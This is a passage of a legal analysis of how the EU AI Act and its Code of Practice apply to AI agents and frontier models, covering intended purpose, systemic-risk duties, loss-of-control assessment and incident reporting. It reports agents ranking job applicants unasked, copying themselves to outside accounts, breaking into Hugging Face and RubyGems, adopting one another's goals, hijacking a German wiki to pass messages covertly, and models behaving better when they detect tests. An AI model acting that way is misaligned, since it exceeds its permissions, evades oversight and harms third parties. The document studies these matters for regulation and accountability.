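The legal requirements depend on how the provider described the assistant. If the provider advertised help with any office task and did not consistently exclude hiring, the assistant would be high-risk under the draft guidelines from its first day on the market. The provider would then have the same duties as the seller of the hiring agent. Many providers will probably prefer to exclude hiring, so that their assistants are not high-risk.

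The firm could still become responsible under Article 25, which makes a deployer or other third party the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives a similar case, in which someone connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. But the office manager did not ask for a ranking. The assistant started ranking applicants by itself, and Article 25 refers to people and companies that change a purpose. On the most natural reading, nobody owes the high-risk duties for the ranking, although the applicants have been subjected to the kind of automated selection that Annex III is meant to control. If the firm finds out and lets the assistant continue, it will have more difficulty arguing that it has not adopted hiring as a purpose.

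The exclusion can also free the original provider from a duty to help whoever takes over its role. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Omnibus amended Article 25 to make the original provider supply technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

### Whether intended purpose works for agents

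Nannini and colleagues believe that legislators were right not to create a legal category for agents. By their account, the Act deliberately regulates AI systems whatever their internal design, so that it need not change with each new kind. How it applies to an agent depends on the field the agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The provider's first task is therefore to list every external action the agent can take, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

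Basing the rules on intended purpose works well for the shopping and hiring agents. They may run on the same model, but an error by the hiring agent can deny someone a job, so it seems sensible to regulate that agent more strictly. A special category for agents would not obviously improve on this approach.

Osmond and Jego overstate how unpredictable AI systems are when they argue that a developer cannot foresee any of the steps a system works out for itself, and that a fixed intended purpose therefore cannot govern such systems. Their objection would also undermine the Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer may be unable to predict which email an assistant will send but can predict that an assistant with access to a company's inbox will come across job applications. Osmond and Jego themselves hold that an agent can do only what its instructions and tools permit, which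 implies that a developer can at least foresee those limits.

Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition may not cover the office assistant when it starts ranking applicants, because nobody has misused it and it may not have interacted with another system in any relevant way. A regulator could interpret the definition broadly enough to cover this case, but the explicit duty to assess such misuse applies only to high-risk systems.

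Osmond and Jego also claim that the distinction between providers and deployers no longer holds when a company downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), builds an agent loop around it and connects it to a live database. The Act at least partly covers this case. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if only its own staff use it, and the same company can also be its deployer.

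Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only in a particular combination of agent software, tools and surroundings, so the maker of the model cannot foresee them. The maker and the company that builds the agent may each meet their own duties without either understanding all the risks. For ordinary agents, this seems a more serious weakness than any doubt about who counts as the provider.

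The office assistant is the hardest case for the view that existing law is enough. Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general agent platforms to exclude high-risk uses by technical means as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest foreseeable requirements. They also recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model, and mention a draft standard's example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. With read-only access, the office assistant might still have ranked the applicants, but it could not have rejected anyone. But Article 15, which would make this advice mandatory, binds only the providers of high-risk systems. The draft guidelines require an exclusion to be clear and consistent across the provider's materials, but they do not require a technical barrier.

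In a footnote from April 2026, Nannini and colleagues set aside as "the domain of science fiction" systems that modify their own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. They may have underestimated how soon this would matter. Three months later, some of the agents in OpenAI's test were adopting one another's goals without any human deciding that they should, though they were not rewriting their own design.

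The two sides disagree less about high-risk systems than they appear to. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. In effect, the Act would keep such an agent out of hiring or credit scoring from December 2027, without any new category. This is a strong safeguard if authorities enforce it, but it does not cover an agent that drifts into the same work from a purpose the Act does not list as high-risk.

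Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. For the office assistant, a provider could use that layer to block access to job applications or require a person's approval before a rejection goes out. More immediately, the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. It could use them to specify who becomes the provider when an AI system takes up a high-risk use that nobody gave it, though its draft on classification describes only changes that a person or company makes.

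## EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The company that sells the office assistant probably pays a developer such as OpenAI or Mistral for access to a model instead of training its own. That developer has separate duties under the AI Act, whatever the assistant is used for. The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. According to the European Commission, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

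### How a model enters the category

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. An agent breaking into one hotel's payment system is therefore not a systemic risk, but a tendency to break into payment systems could be if the model behind the agent runs in thousands of companies.

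A model with high-impact capabilities automatically belongs to the category. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended to 27 July 2026). Engineers usually estimate this figure by multiplying the number of adjustable settings in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion settings trained on 20 trillion fragments comes to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while a model half that size trained on the same data falls below it at 6 × 10^24. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission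 publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The Commission can also decide to put a model in the category if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex also covers the results of capability tests, including the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. Autonomy or tool use can be decisive, according to the Commission, though a highly autonomous model does not necessarily have its own objectives.

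The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### The four duties of Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers in this category. They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

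The duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risks is the one that matters most for models that pursue their own objectives. It covers risks from a model's development, release or use, as well as the sources of those risks. A model's tendency to resist correction could be such a source. But the article does not mention goals, control or alignment, so a provider has to look elsewhere to learn that the duty covers them.

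### Control and goals in recital 110 and the Code

The preamble to the EU AI Act consists of numbered paragraphs called recitals, which impose no duties but which courts use to interpret the articles. *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international work has identified. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

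The Code of Practice is far more explicit. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It says this may emerge from causes such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification or power-seeking.

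An appendix to the Code lists model "propensities", or tendencies, that can be sources of systemic risk. This list comes closer than any other part of the EU's AI rules to naming independent objectives, and its terms fit all three kinds. The hotel break-in showed what the Code calls lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the agent's position would have. The agent that switched off the heating complaint form showed misalignment with human intent. The agent that copied itself to an outside account showed signs of "power-seeking", which the Code puts in inverted commas. The same entry covers "harmful resistance to goal modification".

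Signatories look for these tendencies when identifying risks, but may release a model that has them if they judge the resulting risk acceptable. The four compulsory risks also leave a gap. If agents break into many companies' systems but stop when told to, that isn't loss of control in the Code's sense. The cyber category is written around "enabling" large attacks, which fits a model that helps human hackers better than one that attacks on its own initiative. A signatory should probably still identify such a risk, because the Code also requires it to search for other systemic risks to public security, but it has more discretion over the risks it finds in that search.

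### Loss of control under the Code, step by step

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans to release a model that can run software projects for days. At least two weeks before the model goes on the market, the developer must finalize a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide which ones it can accept. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

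The developer must assess the risk of losing control of the model, however unlikely it thinks that is. It must write scenarios of how this could happen. For example, a model that runs the company's own servers might copy itself elsewhere to avoid being replaced. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate.

The developer then tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. They must also match how customers are likely to use the model, so a model meant for agents should be tested with the tools those agents will have. The testing team needs access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. Under the Code, 20 business days of testing is enough for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must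 also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

The Code counts it as deception when a model behaves better because it has detected a test, and requires testing techniques that minimise this. But the Code cannot supply a technique that works, and Apollo's inconclusive examination of Claude suggests that evaluators do not always have one. The developer must therefore include a safety margin in its judgement, in case tests understate the risk, but it chooses the size of that margin itself.

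The results inform an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. A lower tier might be a model that can finish a week's programming without help, and a higher one a model that can rent servers, copy itself to them and stay running. The Code says developers must define these tiers by capabilities and may also include tendencies. A company can therefore comply with tiers that measure only whether its model could escape, not whether it would try. This is sensible because capabilities are easier to test than tendencies, and a model that cannot escape is safe whatever it is inclined to do. But once a model can escape, the remaining question is whether it would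 try, and the Code gives the least direction on that.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring outputs, releasing the model to a few vetted customers first, and defending against the model's ability to undermine other safeguards. None of these is mandatory, but the safeguards the developer chooses must be appropriate.

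The security rules are more concrete. They class the model itself as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and call for isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that it copies itself elsewhere. A signatory that doesn't use sandboxes must achieve the same result another way. The rules are meant to prevent the model from being stolen or escaping, so they would not necessarily stop an agent that breaks into someone else's server without moving its own weights.

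By the time of release, the developer must normally give the AI Office a report on the model. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and when they would stop being acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. This description could be valuable in a dispute about a model pursuing its own objective, because it records in advance what the developer wanted. The developer must later update the report if the model's tendencies change materially or if a near miss undermines the case for accepting the risk.

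Companies must assign responsibility for this work internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the Code's four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The report focuses on how to divide these roles because it identifies this as the area that most needs clarification.

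### Signatories and companies outside the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

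A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A non-signatory must instead demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A non-signatory also has not committed to the Code's list of risks, so it could argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk of its model. Recital 110 would make that argument difficult for a capable model.

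In practice the Code may set the standard even for providers that don't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, saw the AI Office's first requests for information, dated 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. A company that refuses to sign therefore gains some freedom over method but must show that its method is as good. Meta would at least have a safety framework to build on, which it issued in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares that framework and those of other developers with the Code.

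### Smaller models and the systems built on them

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. It points out that only model providers must address the risk that criminals will use agents for sophisticated cyberattacks, while companies that build agents need only meet general cybersecurity requirements.

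The gap is wider for smaller models. The half-size model from the earlier calculation might run for hours and take many steps without approval if it is connected to good software and tools, yet its provider may have none of the Article 55 duties. A business that customises a larger model usually has none of them either, because those who modify a model count as its providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

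The Commission answers that it can designate a smaller model because of its autonomy or its tools. The Code also requires providers of large models to consider the software that others will foreseeably put around those models. This is a good answer for agents built on large models, since the developer probably understands the model's tendencies better than its customers do. It is weaker for smaller models, because Article 51 allows designation only where capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so autonomy alone is not enough. Much of an agent's autonomy also comes from the software that runs the model in a loop, which Annex XIII takes into account only indirectly.

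The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it, and warned in July 2025 that 10^25 operations might soon capture hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold or measures other than computation. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. Both complaints can be right, because computation is a crude measure that can include an unremarkable large model and miss a capable small one. Raising the threshold would address the drafters' worry but widen the gap for agents.

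### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the Code, each provider sets the level of risk it will accept. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions.

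That criticism goes too far for signatories, because the Code requires them to justify their risk criteria in the framework and explain in the model report how they decided to proceed. They must also record key decisions and show those records to the AI Office on request. Because the framework has to be ready before the release, a company that wants to raise its risk tolerance after a bad test result must revise the framework and record what it changed and why. The criticism is stronger for the public, which sees at most a summary, and for comparisons between companies, since two developers may use different tiers for the same risk.

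A related objection is that the AI Office has to trust providers' own declarations for the most demanding duties. Three civil society groups raise it in an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. One of the groups is The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work. Outside evaluators partly address the objection, though the developer chooses them. The AI Office is also exploring embedded evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise it on them.

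Developers were probably the only ones who could have set the thresholds in 2025, because no regulator had better evidence than they did. That argument becomes weaker with each report the AI Office receives. Once the office has several companies' tiers for loss of control, it can ask the company with the most permissive tiers to explain them.

### Guidance on adequate safeguards for agents

In May 2026, when the duties were already in force, Gardhouse and Oueslati listed questions that the AI Office had not answered: what a provider must do about foreseeable uses of its model in agents, and what safeguards against loss of control would be adequate for an agent.

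The Code partly answers the question about foreseeable uses. A provider's tests must match the systems it plans or is considering for the model, as well as the known uses of similar models, unless the provider can rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer whose previous model ran coding agents would have trouble defending a decision to test the next one only as a chatbot.

The question about safeguards is harder to answer from the text. The Commission replies that the Code already addresses agents, and cites provisions on autonomy, long-term planning, tools and human oversight. Most of these list what a provider should consider. The provision on safeguards suggests ways for models to identify themselves, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A provider can adopt all of these without knowing whether it has done enough, and a regulator would find it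 equally hard to show that it had not.

Vagueness has some advantages. Any list of techniques from July 2025 would look dated by now, and companies might do only what was on it. But guidance could specify a result, such as how quickly an operator must be able to halt an agent, and leave the method open.

The Commission does not appear to think the Act itself needs to change. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has praised it as a strong basis for tackling problems with AI bots, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Guidance may still take some time. On 16 November 2026, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act, was discussing AI agents only as a possible topic for future work (Uuk, 2026).

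### Risks that arise between agents

Several AI agents can cause harm together even when nothing that any one of them does is harmful alone. Suppose hundreds of companies let AI agents manage their cash, and the agents run on models from four developers. One agent detects withdrawals from a bank and moves its company's money out as a precaution. Others detect this and do the same, and by the afternoon the bank has failed. Each agent did something its owner might well have approved of, and none had an independent objective.

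The Code recognises this kind of risk. Its list of tendencies includes "colluding" with other AI systems, as well as poor coordination or conflict with them, and it also names interactions between systems as a source of risk. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity. But Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance on what providers must do about risks at this level, or whether providers are responsible for them at all. In their longer paper with Kolt, Gardhouse and colleagues relate this to what they call the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread over many companies and remains so even if each provider has to disclose information.

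The objection has less force when all the agents run on one company's models, as the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 did. A developer can test its own models in groups, and the Code's references to collusion give signatories a strong reason to do so. In the bank example, each of the four developers could argue that it had tested its own model properly and could not foresee what the other three models would do. The Code's preamble encourages providers to cooperate with the businesses that build on their models, but the Code's measures do not make any of the four responsible for testing the models together.

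## The Hugging Face break-in under the EU AI Act

Article 55 is relevant to the Hugging Face break-in only if the AI Act applied to the models OpenAI was running in July 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether it did, because OpenAI was running an internal test. If the Act applied, OpenAI also had to report the break-in to the AI Office, provided it was a "serious incident" under the Act's definition. That is open to argument too, because the agents stole data without injuring anyone.

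### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model from the Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a customer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The exemption spares laboratories from applying product rules to experiments that may never become products.

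On the plainest reading, Article 2(8) exempts a company's tests of how well its models can hack. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told Euronews in an interview that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview. Scannell thinks the law's drafters never considered agents escaping from tests.

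The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. A hospital's trial of a diagnostic tool on patients fits that definition. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by accident, and nobody had planned to collect data there. A regulator could argue that a test is in real-world conditions whenever the agents can reach the internet, whatever the developer intended, but that stretches the definition a good deal.

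### GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market

The exemption in Article 2(8) is easiest to rule out for the smaller of the two groups of agents. These agents, about one in twenty, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover later tests of a model already on sale. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that the model was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

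OpenAI could argue that the version it was testing lacked the usual safeguards and was not available to customers. This argument seems weak because the Code of Practice tells signatories to test the version with the fewest safeguards, which makes sense only if that version is still the same model. A stronger argument would be that the research model did most of the damage. But the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, and the agents shared their discoveries with one another, so it would be hard to show that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents contributed nothing.

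In August, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, Küsters argues, so Article 2(8) exempted the test and Article 55 did not yet apply. This reasoning is sound for the research model, but it does not address the other model.

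### In-house use of the research model

The strongest argument for applying the Act to the research model is based on recital 97. Under this recital, a provider places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal use is exempt, but according to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the exemption doesn't apply if a product or service depends on the model or if the model affects people's rights. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's guidelines include some internal uses among their examples of placing a model on the market.

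The exception probably applies if a developer's staff use an unreleased model to sort the office mail. If they use the model to write most of the code for a chatbot with millions of customers, it may well be essential to a service, and the developer may have placed it on the market without selling access to it.

The public does not know what OpenAI's staff used the research model for. If they relied on it to build products, recital 97 could bring it under the Act. If they only studied it, OpenAI has a strong argument that it was never a general-purpose model under the Act, whose definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

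In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) tests four readings of Article 2 under which the Act would cover internal use. One relies on the phrase "putting into service", which arguably includes a company starting to use its own system in the EU. Apollo Research reads the testing exemption as applying only before any deployment, internal or external, so a company would lose it once staff start using the system for ordinary work, even if colleagues are still testing it. Pistillo also examines the main objections, including a separate exemption in Article 2(6) for systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

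This argument was already several months old when OpenAI's technical report named an internal research model as the main participant in the break-in. Andrš (2026) took it up in September in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, and concluded that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. This is a fair warning about legal risk, but it does not establish that the Act covered this particular model.

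The Commission has not taken a firm position either. It told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

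### Duties that begin with training

The Commission also relies on its guidelines about a model's lifecycle. As the law firm Arnold & Porter summarises them in *Generally Speaking* (2025), the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run (the long first stage of training), and the provider's obligations continue through all later development and use. The Commission repeated this to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and named loss of control among the risks that providers must assess throughout the lifecycle.

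This seems to contradict Article 2(8), because pre-training is part of development, but the two are consistent if the lifecycle duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market. A developer planning a release would then have to assess risks from the start of training, and the AI Office could check the work once the model was on the market.

That reading fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic was testing Claude models before release, so a regulator could later ask how the company had managed risks during those tests. OpenAI first called its research model "pre-release", then within a week called it a prototype it never meant to release. Both descriptions may have been honest, but the later one makes the model less likely to fall under the Act.

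### When a model escapes

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Euronews noted that the platform operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

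Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. Scannell seems right on the wording, since placing on the market and putting into service are both things a provider does, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues from the Act's purpose, telling MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission could win with this argument because courts interpret EU law in light of its purpose, but judges would have to treat an accident as a kind of supply.

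Even if this theory won, the Act would begin to apply only when the agents got out. OpenAI could still report the incident then, but it would be too late to assess the risk and secure the test environment. The theory therefore supports a duty to report much better than it supports a fine for careless containment.

It would also treat similar conduct differently depending on where the victim was. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had no obvious effect on the EU market, so the escape alone would not bring that break-in under the Act, even though it revealed much the same weakness in OpenAI's controls.

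None of these arguments depends on what the agents were trying to achieve. The same questions about the market and the exemption would arise if an agent with no objective of its own had left its test environment because of a faulty network setting.

### The four harms in Article 3(49)

The duty in Article 55 to report incidents "without undue delay" covers only serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to at least one of four kinds of harm, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists in a commentary on the Commission's draft guidance.

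*Death or serious harm to health.* The agents hurt nobody, so this does not apply.

*Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.* A platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Hugging Face also stopped the intrusion within days, so any disruption was hardly irreversible.

*Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.* Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents collected credentials, some of which may have identified particular people. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) that an intrusion can be a personal data breach under the GDPR even if no human attacker was involved. But a data breach is not always an infringement, because a company can be broken into despite taking every precaution the GDPR requires. A regulator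 would have to show that Hugging Face or OpenAI had broken an obligation. It might argue that OpenAI's software gathered personal data without a legal basis, although the public accounts mention mostly code, credentials and test data.

*Serious harm to property or the environment* is probably the closest fit. The agents took control of at least one machine, altered a repository and copied private code, and Hugging Face had to repair its systems. But the Act does not specify whether stolen data counts as harm to property, or how much damage counts as serious. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized many of the definition's terms as vague or undefined.

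A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that the break-in met none of the four tests, even though the law is supposed to cover loss of control. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that one aim of incident reporting is to create an early warning system. That draft concerns high-risk systems and does not cover reports under Article 55, but the same aim makes sense for models. When an agent pursues an objective nobody gave it, that behaviour is the useful warning, and it may appear long before any of the four harms.

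The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 applies to providers of models. The mismatch makes little difference in the Hugging Face case, because an agent is a system and OpenAI had built both the agents and the models inside them. It matters more when another company builds the agent. The model's developer may then have to report an incident in a product it has never seen, using whatever information its customer chooses to share. The mismatch would also matter if thieves copied a model's weights from a storage server, because no AI system would have malfunctioned.

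### Cybersecurity breaches and the Code's deadlines

The Code of Practice addresses both problems more directly. It calls for evidence of the model's involvement and sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 3(49) lacks. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines for a first report.

| What happened | First report due within |
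|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The break-in at Hugging Face was plainly a cyberattack, and a serious one by most standards. The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. The warnings in May and June would not necessarily have started this period, because staff had seen agents misbehaving but had not connected them to a breach at another company.

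The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, with guidance on what to include. The template, the guidance and the Code are non-binding, and none of them can add a fifth harm to the four in the statute. A company that had refused to sign the Code could therefore argue that it did not have to report a breach that caused none of those harms. That argument would be harder for OpenAI to make, because it signed the Code to show how it complies with Article 55.

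A first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This analysis is the part most likely to reveal that the agents had an objective of their own, because a regulator could compare what they were told to do with what they did. But the company writes the analysis itself, and the EU rules do not require an outside investigation, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

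*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code requires signatories to consider them when they identify risks and reassess their safety frameworks. Signatories need not report a near miss on its own. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and does nothing further, the company might therefore record the incident long before the AI Office hears of it.

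### Why OpenAI reported Hugging Face and not RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. But it had not filed a report on RubyGems by 18 September, a week after outside researchers published their evidence. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company.

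OpenAI has not explained the difference, but its public account of RubyGems suggests a reason. The company described its agents' tasks there as harmless and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, there may have been no serious breach to report. The researchers' evidence that the agents tried to steal access keys suggests otherwise. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only its worst case.

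A third incident complicates that explanation. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. On 7 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on this too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The Next Web's account seems more likely to be right, because it names Regnier and quotes him on the report's contents.

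If OpenAI did report the wiki, severity alone cannot explain its choices. Hennis finds that the wiki fits none of the four harms well, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and agents exchanging messages on an abandoned site did no serious damage to property. RubyGems was worse by any ordinary measure. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading would have looked bad for a company that had just promised to disclose more. The Code also makes it easier to report doubtful cases, because its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Publicity may also have played a part, since OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, after researchers had exposed it.

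OpenAI may also have known less about the RubyGems attack. As Willison pointed out, the company either failed to find it in its own records or found it and kept quiet. The Act treats those two possibilities differently, because a provider cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The Code suggests that signatories monitor public forums and software repositories for signs of how their models behave, which might have revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems attack, but outsiders found both first.

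The "without undue delay" requirement is also hard to enforce without dates. Regnier would not say when the wiki report arrived, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly. The report was prompt if it reached Brussels in June but probably late if it arrived in September, assuming the incident was reportable.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The clearest link to the market would have been missing if OpenAI had run every agent on the research model. If the agents had only read files and left, it would be harder to call the result serious harm to property. A company that had refused to sign the Code would have no five-day deadline. A later incident could reveal just as much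 about an agent's objectives without that market link, clear harm to property, or a company that had signed the Code.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. Its main enforcement powers are in four articles of the Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for the evaluation, including the source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that an evaluation can take place before a model's release. That power seems hard to reconcile with the official's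 assurance that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, unless the Commission means to inspect such models without penalising anyone.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, giving incomplete information, refusing access or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It does not have to show anything about the model's intentions, so it can impose a fine even if nobody works out why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI's concession that it could have responded earlier to some signals would be useful evidence of negligence.

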